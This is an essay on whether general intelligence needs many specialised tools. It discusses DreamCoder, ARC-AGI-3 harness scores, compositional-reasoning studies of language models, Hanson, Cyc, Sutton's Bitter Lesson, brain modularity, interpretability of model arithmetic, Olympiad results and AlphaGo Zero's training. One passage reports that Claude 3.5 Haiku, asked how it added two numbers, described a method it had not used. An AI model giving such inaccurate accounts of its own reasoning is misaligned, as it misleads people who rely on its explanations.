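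One test used 60 physical laws and mathematical identities from students' revision sheets. DreamCoder started with arithmetic and some general functions for handling lists, and it received numerical examples of each law or identity. After eight cycles it had learned 93% of the laws and identities. Along the way it built the basic operations on vectors and a general inverse-square pattern that it used for both gravity and electric force.

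This is good evidence that a short list of tools can grow into a working language for a whole field. But the system had human help. The revision sheets already showed which quantities belong together in a law, which is much of what physicists had to discover. Ellis and colleagues also chose the starting functions for each field, fitted the network to the type of data, and supplied training problems ranging from easy to hard. Without easy problems, the system would have found no solutions from which to extract its first new tools. Computing time also rose steeply when the system started with fewer functions. With a minimal set taken from the 1959 version of the programming language Lisp, 20 exercises of the sort found in introductory courses took about five days on 64 processors.

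DreamCoder also learned a separate library for each field, so its tower-building functions did not help it edit text. A system that handles the full range of problems humans can solve would need tools that work across fields, or a way to learn a new library quickly for each new kind of problem.

### The ARC puzzles and games

Chollet designed ARC so that each puzzle would be new to the system taking the test. A puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The winner of the first public competition, in 2020, wrote functions for cropping, recolouring and moving parts of a grid, and a program that searched through short chains of them. The program solved about a fifth of the hidden puzzles.

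By 2025 the leading entries searched differently. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the technical report on that year's competition, the main theme was the "refinement loop", in which a system produces a candidate for one puzzle, gets feedback, and improves it over many rounds, as the programmer of the school timetable did. Some entries evolved programs this way, and others put a commercial language model inside the loop. Others adjusted the numbers inside small neural networks, and networks with only 7 million parameters and no earlier training got good results.

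ARC-AGI-3, the third series, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. Scores depend on finishing the levels and on how few actions the player needs compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one harness and 99.9% in another. A harness is the ordinary software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to act.

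The two harnesses differ in memory, so this result does not prove that better tools make a model much more capable. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra carries forward only the notes it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations instead of letting them overflow. Neither provides a maze solver or a search program. The two headline scores also come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scores 62.7% in the Standard harness and 98.6% in the Provider Adapter. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

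Earlier that summer OpenAI had looked into why an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did badly on the same games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the record grew too long. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the old messages, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but the explanation makes sense, because combining steps is of little use if the solver forgets the result of each one.

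The comparison therefore doesn't measure how much added tools help, but it does show that a model may already have the skills for a long task and still fail because it loses track of its intermediate results. It also means that scores from different harnesses are a poor measure of progress. TNW admits that its launch coverage compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

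A separate set of runs is more relevant to Clemmensen's proposal. These runs used a harness called PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run its own code. ARC Prize watched it build a new set of tools for each game, including programs to read the board, search for moves and make plans. In one maze game with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote a program for finding a route, added one for combat and another for patrols, and used a fourth to check its predictions against what happened. Astra was doing M's job, at least on a small scale, by taking a problem and building a solver from fairly standard parts. ARC Prize gives no PRO-LONG score to compare with the other two, so we can't tell from these runs either how much the tools helped.

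OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, says the model "saturates" ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra is AGI. It acknowledges that the real world is messier than the benchmark's games, which have fixed rules, no chance events and a definite end. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the typical human player on 96% of levels, contrary to ARC Prize's earlier expectation that AI systems would need many more actions than people even when they succeeded.

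### Can language models combine what they know?

Outsiders can't tell which combinations of methods Astra's training included, so its game-playing programs may be less original than they look. Researchers mostly use smaller models and invented tasks to test whether language models can combine skills in new ways.

Early results were discouraging. *Faith and Fate* (2023), by Nouha Dziri and colleagues, tested models on long multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation task, all of which take many simple steps. GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications right. Models trained on many worked examples did almost perfectly on problems of the same size but failed on larger ones. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of calculations they had seen before, not following a general procedure. Small errors also add up, so a model that gets each step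 right 95% of the time completes a twenty-step chain correctly only 36% of the time.

Models have become far stronger since then, but they still have some of this weakness. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) accept in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* that current models solve some problems beyond human ability, but describe the models as unreliable at solving new problems by combining familiar ones.

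In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked whether training could fix this. They invented 25 functions that alter a string of text, gave them meaningless names, and taught them to Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model. They then hid the definitions and used reinforcement learning, in which the model tries answers and rewards for correct ones strengthen whatever produced them. They tested the model on combinations of functions that had not appeared in this second stage.

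Practice on single functions brought accuracy on them to about 90%, but accuracy stayed below 25% on two-step combinations and was close to zero on longer ones. Practice on two-step combinations also improved accuracy on longer ones, from about 5% to 30% on three steps and from 1% to 15% on four. The kind of training mattered too, since a version trained to imitate its own correct solutions to the same two-step problems never got above 2.6% on three steps.

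These gains are real but modest. A model that got every function right 90% of the time and lost nothing by combining them would solve about 73% of three-step problems. The string task is also easier than M's job in one important way, because the question states which functions to apply and in what order, so the model only has to carry them out. Yuan and colleagues did find some transfer to Countdown, where the player must combine given numbers to reach a target and so also has to work out which steps to take. A model that already had the basic Countdown skills reached 35% on a harder level after practising combinations only on strings.

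Several other experiments also found that models need practice at combining skills. *OMEGA* (2025) had already found that models trained separately on two mathematical skills usually failed when a problem needed both. Kong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules*, used string functions like Yuan's and left one skill out of the reinforcement learning. Practising combinations that included the missing skill repaired the gap, but practising the skill by itself did not. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the single skills, while training on single skills might not be enough for the combinations.

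The effect also appears outside toy tasks. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of problems in which solving the second required the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a model with 4 billion parameters reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after ordinary reinforcement learning. A model with 30 billion parameters reached 78%, compared with 58%.

However, reinforcement learning is a kind of search, and it has nothing to reward until the model succeeds by chance. In *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026), success on four-step string problems was too rare for reinforcement learning to work from the start, and the model's success rate stayed below 3%. A warm-up on worked combinations brought the rate to between 40% and 48%, depending on the set of functions, and reinforcement learning then raised it to between 50% and 61%. DreamCoder similarly needed easy problems,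 and GPS needed a programmer who could say which differences mattered.

Researchers disagree about whether such training creates anything new. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught small models an unfamiliar kind of arithmetic, in which some problems are easier to solve forwards from the starting number and others backwards from the result. Models that had seen only one method levelled off at 50% to 60% accuracy on longer problems. A model that had seen both, and at first chose between them at random, learned to match the method to the problem and got at least 95% right. Most of the improvement therefore came from algorithm selection, as in SATzilla, and the researchers saw no new methods emerge.

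Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, saw something closer to library learning. Their model first learned to simplify expressions one step at a time. During reinforcement learning, it began merging several steps into one and reusing the merged steps in other problems. The researchers found a similar effect in an existing language model that simplified logic circuits. In 16 tries, the trained model could reach compressed solutions that the original model rarely produced in 1,024. The two findings are compatible because the merged steps are new tools made entirely of steps the model already knew.

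Combinations that need a different kind of idea are harder. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found that models could join programming skills they had learned separately, but still scored near zero when a problem called for a qualitatively different solution. The shape of a solution also matters, as well as its length. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) found in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* that models learned Countdown solutions that split evenly into smaller parts before they learned lopsided ones, and that some lopsided ones remained fragile. Most of these experiments used small models, so the near-zero results don't set a limit for a system like Astra.

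The model may not need to process the whole chain at once. Zhang and colleagues trained models inside a harness that keeps a long document outside the model and lets the model write code to split it up. The code sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and then combines the answers. Each copy receives only a short task similar to those in training, even when the full problem is far longer. A model trained this way only on short tasks could handle versions 2 to 64 times as long. It also did well on tasks from a different field that called for the same way of splitting the work, such as finding mathematical analogies after training on similarities in writing style. A trained solver of this kind can also serve as a component of a larger one, so it is a tool in the full sense used here. However, these tasks all divide into pieces that the model can already handle, and for many hard problems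 nobody yet knows what the right pieces are.

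## Do hard problems need complex solvers of their own?

The string puzzles that Yuan and colleagues gave their model used 25 basic functions. Hanson thinks a system able to do most of the world's work would need vastly more parts, most of them useful for only a narrow range of jobs. If he is right, a short list of tools won't be enough, however well M combines them.

### Hanson's case for detail

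Robin Hanson's evidence comes mostly from economic life. In AI Impacts' 2019 interview *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he says that a few general tools are very valuable, but the many specific ones are worth more in total. He says this is true of what people learn at school or at work, and of whatever gives one company or nation an advantage over another.

Suppose the second most valuable tool is worth half as much as the first, the third is worth a third as much as the first, and so on. With a million tools, the ten best would account for only about a fifth of the total value. These numbers are invented, but they follow a power law, as Hanson says the value of tools does.

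Hanson thinks people miss the pattern because they picture intelligence as something academic. Admirers of the mathematician John von Neumann imagine he was better than others at about five core things and find it hard to believe he was better at 100,000 small ones. Hanson replies that biology and industry, where the evidence is much clearer, advance through many small improvements.

Hanson and Yudkowsky had earlier argued about Douglas Engelbart, whose team showed the public the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had many of the key ideas decades early, and he wanted his team to use its tools to build better tools. The team never became radically productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson explains this by saying that a tool needs "thousands of small insights" as well as key ideas, and that these insights usually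 come from a large community of builders and users.

This is good evidence that useful solvers contain a lot of detail. It is weaker evidence about M, because people made all of these tools, and a person who can learn to write timetabling software can also learn to design a pump. We can't tell how complicated the maker has to be by counting the finished tools. Hanson accepts that the human brain is a better test, since it is arguably the only strong and broad system we have.

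### The brain as a very large toolbox

Hanson has suggested how evolution could make a general brain out of narrow parts. He starts with single-celled organisms, which live by turning the materials around them into the ones they need, using enzymes to drive the reactions. A cell that can live in many environments keeps a large stock of enzymes, including many it doesn't currently need. Keeping the extra enzymes takes energy, but with them random mutation has many more ways to produce a useful new combination.

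He also gives a simple example with logic gates, the basic switches of a computer. A circuit has four input lines, four output lines and sixteen gates. Hanson says four gates could already produce every mapping from inputs to outputs, but that evolution finds new mappings easily only with sixteen, because many different circuits then do the same job and the search is less likely to get stuck. The figure of four must be a mistake, because there are 16^16 such mappings, about 2 × 10^19, and four two-input gates allow fewer than 10^16 different circuits. But the argument for spare parts doesn't depend on that figure.

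By analogy, a general brain would have a very large set of mental tools and some simple ways to search for combinations of them. Hanson points out that people use a smaller volume of brain for a task as they get better at it, that they often recover abilities after brain damage, and that losing half the brain may not greatly reduce performance. But the same would probably be true of a brain made of general-purpose learning tissue, so these facts aren't evidence for a toolbox in particular.

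Hanson also concedes quite a lot to Clemmensen. A simple procedure that searches for combinations of tools is a meta-solver, and Hanson thinks every human brain may have one. He disagrees with Clemmensen mainly about the size of T.

People learn much of the detail they need to solve hard problems after birth. Hanson told AI Impacts that human and chimpanzee brains have similar architectures, and that modest improvements in abilities such as watching, copying and speaking let people accumulate knowledge through culture. Without that culture, he says, a person would not be much better than a chimpanzee. So a person who can design a pump has learned most of the relevant detail from other people.

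### "Knowledge is power"

The AI researchers Lenat and Feigenbaum made a similar case thirty years before Hanson's exchange with Clemmensen. Their *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987) proposed the "Knowledge Principle", which holds that a program does a complex task well mainly because of what it knows about the task's field. They thought only a small part of this knowledge could be generalised across fields without losing most of its power.

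Their main example was Dendral, a program that Feigenbaum and others at Stanford built to work out the structure of molecules. For one compound with 20 carbon atoms, 43 hydrogen atoms and a nitrogen atom, the number of possible structures fell as they added chemical knowledge:

| Latest source of information | Structures left |
|---|---|
| Limits of three-dimensional space | 42,867,912 |
| How many bonds each atom can form | 14,715,814 |
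| Rules of thumb for mass spectrometry | 1,284,792 |
| Basic chemistry | 1,074,648 |
| Rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR) | 1 |

They remarked that one could speed up a blind search by using 43 million processors, or could simply ask chemists how they avoid searching. The chemists' knowledge plays the same role as the guide in the arithmetic of tool chains, except that people wrote it. The table slightly overstates how much that knowledge achieved. The first four sources still left more than a million structures, and narrowing those to one relied on applying rules to new data, an NMR spectrum of the molecule.

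Lenat and Feigenbaum thought that 50 to 1,000 if-then rules would make a program competent at many narrow tasks, and that about as many again would take it much of the way to expert level. But such a program was hopeless outside its field. In their example, a program for skin diseases diagnoses measles in a ten-year-old car with reddish spots. They argued that a system needs a broad layer of common sense to fall back on to avoid such mistakes, and estimated that this would take hundreds of thousands of facts, or perhaps a few million.

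They also doubted that intelligence needed a sophisticated new method of reasoning. They thought researchers already understood deduction, induction and analogy well enough, but had too little content to apply them to. In their view, a simple M would be enough once somebody had supplied that content.

### What happened to Cyc

In 1984, Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project that employed people to write common-sense facts and rules in formal logic. The plan was to continue until the system had enough knowledge to read and learn for itself. Lenat (1995) wrote that Cyc was approaching this transition and that hopes for the next ten years were "very high". MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years’ Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that Cyc's makers considered it ready for use after 31 years.

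The takeoff never came. Liu reports in *Cyc* that the project took 2,000 person-years and 200 million dollars to build 30 million rules, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. That is about seven dollars and eight minutes of work per rule, which is not expensive, but 30 million is about ten times the few million facts that Lenat and Feigenbaum had expected to need.

Cyc was a single project that used one style of logic and was developed largely in private, so its failure doesn't prove that common sense needs less content than Lenat thought. In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus argues that somebody still has to do what Lenat attempted and get machines to represent common sense and reason with it. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) proposes joining language models to a system like Cyc, because Cyc can show every step of an argument and the source of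 each fact.

Hanson's 2008 defence of Cyc provides a better test. He said that AIs able to use Cyc's database should be feasible well before AIs able to use ordinary human writing. He also expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge if knowing a lot was nearly as important as Lenat believed. Language models instead learned from enormous quantities of ordinary writing and made little use of Cyc. Lenat and Hanson were right that a capable system has to know a great deal, but they overestimated how much of that knowledge people would have to organise first.

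### The Bitter Lesson

Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, argues in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over seventy years of AI research, general methods that exploit more computing power have repeatedly beaten methods that rely on human knowledge, "and by a large margin". In his view, researchers build in what they know because it helps at once, and computing power usually grows too slowly for general methods to do better within a single project, but over a longer period the built-in knowledge hinders progress.

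Sutton's examples include chess, where deep search beat the world champion in 1997, and Go, where search combined with learning succeeded twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs with hand-written knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and neural networks, which used even less human knowledge, later improved on those methods. Similarly, in computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors for edges and shapes.

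The record is less clear-cut than Sutton suggests. Deep Blue, the 1997 chess computer, scored positions with thousands of hand-chosen features and used an opening book that grandmasters helped write. The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that human ingenuity also went into the design of image-recognition networks, which treat an object the same way wherever it appears in the picture. Still, the hand-written part of the best systems shrank a great deal in all four fields.

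Sutton also says that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that people should build in only the methods that can find and capture that complexity. Readers often miss this and take him to be arguing that intelligence is simple. He and Hanson agree that a good solver is full of detail, but disagree about whether people have to put it there.

### One learning system or many specialised ones?

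If training can supply the detail, a human baby might start with little more than a good way to learn. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine*, a LessWrong essay, argues that people learn all their significant mental methods, and are born with only the learning and reward machinery, a rough layout and a small library of simple circuits. The opposing view, which the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby made popular, is that the mind is a collection of evolved programs for jobs such as recognising faces and choosing mates.

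#### What fits in the genome

The size of the genome limits how much detail could be inborn. Human DNA has about 3.1 billion letters. Each is one of four, so it carries two bits, for a total of about 775 million bytes. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying the neuron at the far end of each connection takes about 37 bits, so a complete wiring list would need about 460 trillion bytes, roughly 600,000 times as much as the genome can hold.

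The genome must therefore contain rules for growing a brain, and most of the detail in the finished wiring must come from chance, repetition and experience. The LessWrong essay notes that genes could specify each connection in a brain of 1,000 neurons or fewer, but a larger brain has to repeat a pattern. The first visual area of the human cortex contains about 200 million neurons, yet the genetic instructions for it may be no longer than those for a much smaller area.

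The genome's 775 million bytes aren't strictly an upper limit, because DNA does nothing by itself. A fertilised egg supplies the machinery that reads the genes, and the growing body supplies chemical signals that indicate each cell's position. The length of a genome, like the length of a computer program, depends on what reads it. But the genes also encode most of that machinery, and people share much of it with mice and even yeast, so it probably contains little that is specific to human thought.

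However, the human genome has plenty of room for a toolbox with thousands of specialised tools. Perhaps a tenth of human DNA has a function that natural selection preserves, and much of that concerns organs other than the brain. But even a tenth is 78 million bytes, or about two million lines of code at 40 bytes a line. A short genome may also have been very hard to find, since evolution took billions of years to produce it.

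#### Rewired ferrets and faces

Experiments on rewired brains support the universal-learner view. In 2000 Sharma and colleagues redirected the nerves from ferrets' eyes to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. That area developed the edge-sensitive cells typical of the visual cortex, and the ferrets could see with it, though not as well as usual. Some blind people navigate by clicking their tongues and listening to the echoes, a skill for which no human ancestor needed a specialised circuit. Brain scans in 2011 showed that they process the echoes mainly in areas that normally process vision.

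Face recognition is the best evidence that some hard problems need solvers of their own. Some adults lose only the ability to recognise faces after brain damage, and much rarer patients lose the ability to recognise objects but can still recognise faces. If a single general recogniser did both jobs, it would be hard to explain why either ability can survive without the other. The specialised areas of the cortex are also in nearly the same places in everyone.

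But a specialised brain region may not have been specialised at birth. Six-month-old babies can tell monkey faces apart about as well as human ones, but by nine months they are better with human faces. *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (Arcaro and colleagues, 2017) reports that monkeys raised without seeing any faces did not develop the usual face-selective patches in the brain. However, Murty and colleagues (2020) had people who were blind from birth explore 3D-printed faces by touch, and found a face-selective response in much the same place as in sighted people.

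The two results conflict less than they seem to, because blind people have some experience of faces by touch. Perhaps genes fix the long-range connections that make one patch of cortex a good place to learn about faces. The brain would then have many inborn starting points but learn most of the finished detail from experience. This is closer to universal learning than to a collection of ready-made programs, but it isn't the blank slate some enthusiasts describe.

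#### Physics without a physics module

People can also do theoretical physics, chemistry and computer science, none of which could have helped anyone survive in the Stone Age. In the 2017 discussion on LessWrong, one commenter used this to argue that a machine probably won't reach human level in chemistry long before it does in mechanical engineering, since the same general abilities would produce both.

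Another commenter replied that a real toolbox holds a saw, a drill and a screwdriver, not a separate tool for building each kind of furniture. Each tool does one kind of step, but someone with enough of them can build furniture that the toolmakers never thought of. The example of physics therefore rules out a separate inborn module for every field, which hardly anyone believes in, but it doesn't rule out a large set of narrow tools that people combine in new ways.

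Yudkowsky himself had once described intelligence in similar terms. His early paper *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* accused AI researchers of "physics envy", the wish to find one simple principle behind everything, and presented human intelligence as a large system of specialised parts that depend on each other. His later argument in the foom debate requires only that one project could produce this complexity, by whatever means, so the two sides were not divided over whether minds are simple or complex.

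### What training puts inside a model

Software allows a more direct test because anyone can compare the code people wrote with what the machine learned. Andrej Karpathy's *nanoGPT*, a teaching program, defines and trains a copy of the smallest version of GPT-2 in about 600 lines of code. Training takes about four days on eight graphics processors and produces a network of 124 million learned numbers. At two bytes each, these numbers take up roughly ten thousand times as much space as the code.

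The comparison understates the human contribution, because the code relies on large software libraries and trains on about nine billion word fragments that people wrote. But nobody designed the 124 million numbers. This is consistent with Legg's theorem, under which a very general predictor must be complex but its complexity can come from data.

The training may still have found a short method and stored it in a bulky way, in which case the finished solver wouldn't be complex in Hanson's sense. Researchers have looked inside networks to see what they do, and arithmetic is a good subject because most people know a short method for it.

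Nikankin and colleagues, in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), traced how several language models solve simple arithmetic problems. The models relied mostly on a small set of neurons, each responding to a simple pattern in the numbers, rather than on a single procedure like the one children learn. For 226 − 68, for example, one neuron might respond when the answer lies between 150 and 180, and another when it leaves a certain remainder when divided by a particular number. Each neuron makes the answers that fit its pattern a little more likely, and together they make the correct answer, 158, the most likely. The researchers called this a "bag of heuristics", and it explained most of the models' accuracy.

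This is a small version of Hanson's toolbox, applied to a task that a few lines of code could do. It also helps explain why the models in *Faith and Fate* failed on longer multiplications, since a collection of patterns that covers three-digit numbers need not cover five-digit ones.

Kantamneni and Tegmark later found, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), that three mid-sized models represent a number partly as positions on several circles, like the hands of a clock. Turning a hand 36 steps and then 59 more leaves it where 95 would be. A circle with ten positions tracks the last digit, and one with a hundred tracks the last two. Some of the neurons that seem to follow separate rules of thumb may therefore be parts of a more regular method.

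In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two routes to add 36 and 59. One estimates the sum, and the other works out from the 6 and the 9 that its last digit is 5. If the estimate narrows the sum to ten consecutive numbers, the last digit determines which one is correct. When asked how it did the sum, the model instead described the standard school method of carrying the one.

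The same last-digit component was also active in quite different texts, such as one where the model had to infer a journal's year of publication from its volume number. It is therefore a tool in the sense used here, and training produced it without anyone setting out to create it.

Training sometimes finds a compact method. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda and colleagues trained a tiny network on addition that wraps round at 113, as hours wrap round at 12. The network first memorised its examples. Much later it developed a general method based on rotations, and then lost most of the memorised answers. But this network was trained on only one kind of problem, thousands of times over, in conditions very different from those of a model learning from the whole internet.

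Each of these studies covers only a small part of what a model does, and researchers who examine neurons one by one may find separate heuristics partly because of their method. Within those limits, the evidence favours Hanson on what solvers are like, because the trained solver is a complicated mix of special cases and reusable parts. Since a short learning program can produce such a solver, the evidence also favours Sutton on where solvers come from.

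### Specialists and generalists at the Mathematical Olympiad

A single trained network could still be a specialist. One participant in the 2017 discussion said that for AI to become more general without becoming more complicated to build, systems would repeatedly have to learn for themselves what researchers had adjusted by hand. Otherwise, he expected progress to come as it does in ordinary software, by adding subsystems and covering more special cases.

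One such change took place at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest of six very hard problems for school students. In July 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems. AlphaProof wrote proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 combined a language model with a hand-written engine for geometric deduction. People first translated the problems into formal language. Together the systems solved four problems and scored 28 points out of 42, one short of a gold medal. Some solutions took up to three days, whereas students get nine hours over two days.

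A year later DeepMind used a version of its general model Gemini with a mode called Deep Think. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in ordinary English, within the students' time limit. It solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI announced the same score for an experimental general-purpose model, though it had arranged its own grading.

The comparison is uncontrolled, because the problems were different and a year of other improvements separated the two attempts. DeepMind had also given Deep Think a collection of good solutions to mathematical problems and some general advice on Olympiad questions, so this general system had some specialized preparation. Specialized systems had improved too. Harmonic, a start-up, reported that its system also solved five of the 2025 problems, with proofs in Lean.

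But Gemini, the generalist, no longer needed a separate engine for geometry or a person to translate the questions. At least in mathematics, this is evidence against Armstrong's worry that some obstacle might force a generalist to perform far worse than a specialist. It also fits the third picture of general intelligence, in which a system makes special-purpose methods as it needs them, though Gemini must still contain the detail about geometry.

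In other fields, specialists remain ahead or need much less computing power. A chess program such as Stockfish plays far better than any human on an ordinary laptop. Using a huge language model for the same job would be wasteful, so a general system should just run Stockfish. One of Hanson's readers wrote in 2017 that he could run a different program for each task, and that anything unable to do the same wasn't really AGI. When a good specialist already exists, M only needs information about it.

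### What the learned detail costs

When nobody has built the specialist, M has to acquire the detail, and training it to do so still depends on people collecting the data. AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century, often spending months on a single protein. The program's designers didn't have to write down how each protein folds, but they needed the results of those experiments. Even a better learning method would have had very few structures to learn from in 1970.

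Language models also owe much of their breadth to work that people had already done. They use enormous computing power, as Sutton's lesson recommends, but they also absorb a huge amount of human knowledge. In Patel's interview *Richard Sutton*, Sutton is doubtful about them for this reason and expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them. If he is right, the supply of human text may have made learning look easier than it will be in fields where nobody has written the answers down.

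Learning a heap of heuristics for arithmetic also takes far more computation than writing the ordinary method, and the finished network does far more computation for each sum than that method would. This is worthwhile when nobody knows how to write the program, as with recognising a face, but wasteful when a few lines of code would do, so a practical M would call a calculator.

Testing whether a solver works can also take a long time. Goldblum and colleagues calculate that 20,000 test cases would be enough to pick out a good solver from an astronomical number of candidates. A computer that scores one timetable per second can score 20,000 in a few hours. If each case is a patient in a drug trial, collecting that many may take years, and if each is a school trying a new curriculum, there may never be enough. Improving M would not change how long a child takes to grow up, although a better M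 might need fewer cases.

Lenat and Feigenbaum pointed out that every task requires a certain minimum of knowledge before anyone can state it properly. The school's programmer had to learn that chemistry needs the laboratory and that one teacher works only three days a week. General knowledge about schools would help M work out which facts it needs, but M would still have to get those facts from this school.

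So learning the detail doesn't fully solve Hanson's problem, because it replaces a shortage of programmers with a shortage of data, computing power and feedback. How scarce these are varies by field. Go is about as favourable as a hard problem can be, since its rules fit on a page, a computer can play as many games as it has time for, and every game ends with a reliable score.

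## How did AlphaGo Zero teach itself Go, and what did that show?

AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and improved by training a neural network on games it played against itself. AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated Lee Sedol, used two networks. One, first trained to imitate human experts, suggested moves, and the other estimated who was winning. The program also checked this estimate by quickly playing positions out to the end of the game, and it took in board features designed by people. AlphaGo Zero combined the two networks into one, dropped the quick playouts, and took in only the stones on the board.

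### How it chooses a move

The network takes the current position and the seven before it, and produces two outputs. The first is a probability for each of the 362 possible moves (a stone on any of the 361 points, or a pass). The second is a value v between −1 and 1 that estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, where 1 means a certain win.

The network could play Go alone by always picking its most probable move, but the program plays far better when it also looks ahead. It can't check every possible sequence, because a player typically has about 250 legal moves, which gives about four billion ways to play the next four moves. AlphaGo Zero uses Monte Carlo tree search, which runs 1,600 short simulations before each move and uses the network to choose which moves to explore.

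Each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves already in the search tree until it reaches a new position. The network evaluates that position once, and the search updates the average value of every move along the path. At each step of the path, the search takes the move a with the highest score:

Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

Here, Q(a) is the average value of the positions the search has reached through a, and P(a) is the network's probability for a, known as its prior. N(a) is the number of times the search has tried a, and N is the total for all moves from that position. The constant c controls how much the search explores. The second part of the score is larger for moves with a high prior, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often.

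Suppose c is 1 and the search has made 100 visits, all to two moves:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 80 | 0.50 | 0.50 + 0.6 × 10/81 ≈ 0.574 |
| B | 0.3 | 20 | 0.45 | 0.45 + 0.3 × 10/21 ≈ 0.593 |

B looks slightly worse so far, but the search has tried it much less, so it visits B next. If B's average stays at 0.45, the search visits it four times in a row and then returns to A. The order also depends on how the remaining 0.1 of the prior is divided among the other moves. An untried move starts with a value of 0, so a single move with the whole 0.1 would score 0.1 × 10/1 = 1 and be visited first. If a hundred moves share it equally, each scores only 0.01, so the search doesn't visit them yet.

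After the simulations, the program normally plays the move with the most visits. For the first 30 moves of a training game, it instead chooses at random, with probability proportional to visits, and throughout training it adds some noise to the priors. This randomness varies the games and lets the search try moves that the network would have ruled out.

### How it learns

For each position in a training game, the program stores π(a), which is the search's final probability for each move, and z, the result of the game. The result is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if that player lost. Gradient descent then adjusts the network's learned numbers, θ, to reduce the loss:

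(z − v)² − Σ π(a) × log P(a) + k × ‖θ‖²

The first part penalises a wrong forecast of the result. The second penalises the network for giving low probabilities to moves that the search preferred. The third, with a very small constant k, discourages extreme values of θ.

If the search in the example had stopped after 100 visits early in a game, π would be 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, while the network gave them 0.6 and 0.3. The second part of the loss would be about 0.65, and it would fall to 0.50 if the network's probabilities matched π. If the player then won the game, a forecast of v = 0.5 would add 0.25 to the loss. Training would therefore raise both the probability of A and the estimate of the player's chances.

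This forms an improvement loop because the search usually picks better moves than the network does alone. The network is trained to match those choices, and the better network then makes the next search stronger. The rules determine who won each game, so the results provide an outside check on training, and the network can't lower its loss for long just by matching its own predictions.

AlphaGo Zero's network plays much better when it searches ahead. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* reports that the finished network had an Elo rating of 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it. A lead of 200 points means winning about three games in four. To guard against changes for the worse, the researchers let a new network produce training games only after it had won more than 55% of 400 games against the best network so far.

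The loop changes the numbers in the network but not how the program learns. The selection rule, the loss and the network's design stay the same throughout a run. A better network produces better training data, but the program does not improve how it learns from that data. The researchers made such improvements themselves, for instance by tuning the search's settings before the main run and again before a longer one. In the notation used earlier, the training procedure is a fixed M, and the player that keeps improving is S_P. Recursive self-improvement would require M to improve as well.

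### The two training runs

In the main run, AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games over about three days, running 1,600 simulations in about 0.4 seconds for each move. It overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours and beat it 100–0 after 72. AlphaGo Zero played that match on one machine with four of Google's AI chips, while AlphaGo Lee used 48.

A second run, with a network twice as deep, lasted about 40 days and produced 29 million games. This version beat AlphaGo Master, which had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, by 89 games to 11. Master used the same learning method but had started from human games and used hand-designed features.

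The training took only three days but required a lot of computing. At 0.4 seconds a move, and assuming 200 moves a game, one machine playing one game at a time would need about 12 years to play 4.9 million games. Finishing in three days would take about 1,500 such machines playing at once.

The researchers also trained a network of the same design to predict human experts' moves. This network was stronger at first, but the self-taught program was beating it within 24 hours. The human-trained network remained better at predicting professionals' moves, getting 54% right, against 49% for the self-taught program after three days of self-play. In Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Learns to Learn Entirely on Its Own*, the computer scientist Satinder Singh comments that a system trained to imitate people can at best learn to imitate them.

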